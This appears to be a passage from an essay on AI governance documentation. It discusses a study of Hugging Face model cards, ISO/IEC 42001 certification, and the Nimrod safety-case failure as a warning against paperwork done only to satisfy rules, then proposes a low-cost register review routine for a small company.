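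In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face and found that the sections on limitations and evaluation were filled in much less often than the section on training. They also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor cards or none, and found a moderate association between the new cards and more weekly downloads. Documentation may therefore influence which model people choose, although a download is not evidence that they chose a safer one. Muhammad and colleagues cite two studies that reported better resilience, reputation or customer trust after organisations adopted ISO/IEC 42001, but the gains in reputation and trust could come from the certificate alone.

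The main objection to such documents is that people complete them to satisfy a rule and then ignore them. For example, in 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, and that those involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe. A small company could easily make the same mistake by assuming its cameras are secure and collecting only the test results that support this. AI tools make the mistake even easier, because they can draft a polished technical file in minutes without anyone testing a camera.

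The reply is that the Nimrod safety case failed because nobody seriously tried to prove it wrong, and that a company without records is even less likely to notice a mistake. The example company can guard against empty paperwork by having somebody other than the author look for evidence against each claim, and by linking each register entry to a decision. Reviewing four entries twice a year, at an hour each, would cost about €400 a year at the €50 an hour assumed for reviewing corrections. At each review, the owner should note any action the entry led to, such as holding back an update or buying a test. If an entry has led to no action after two years, the company should shorten it or find out whether anyone reads it.
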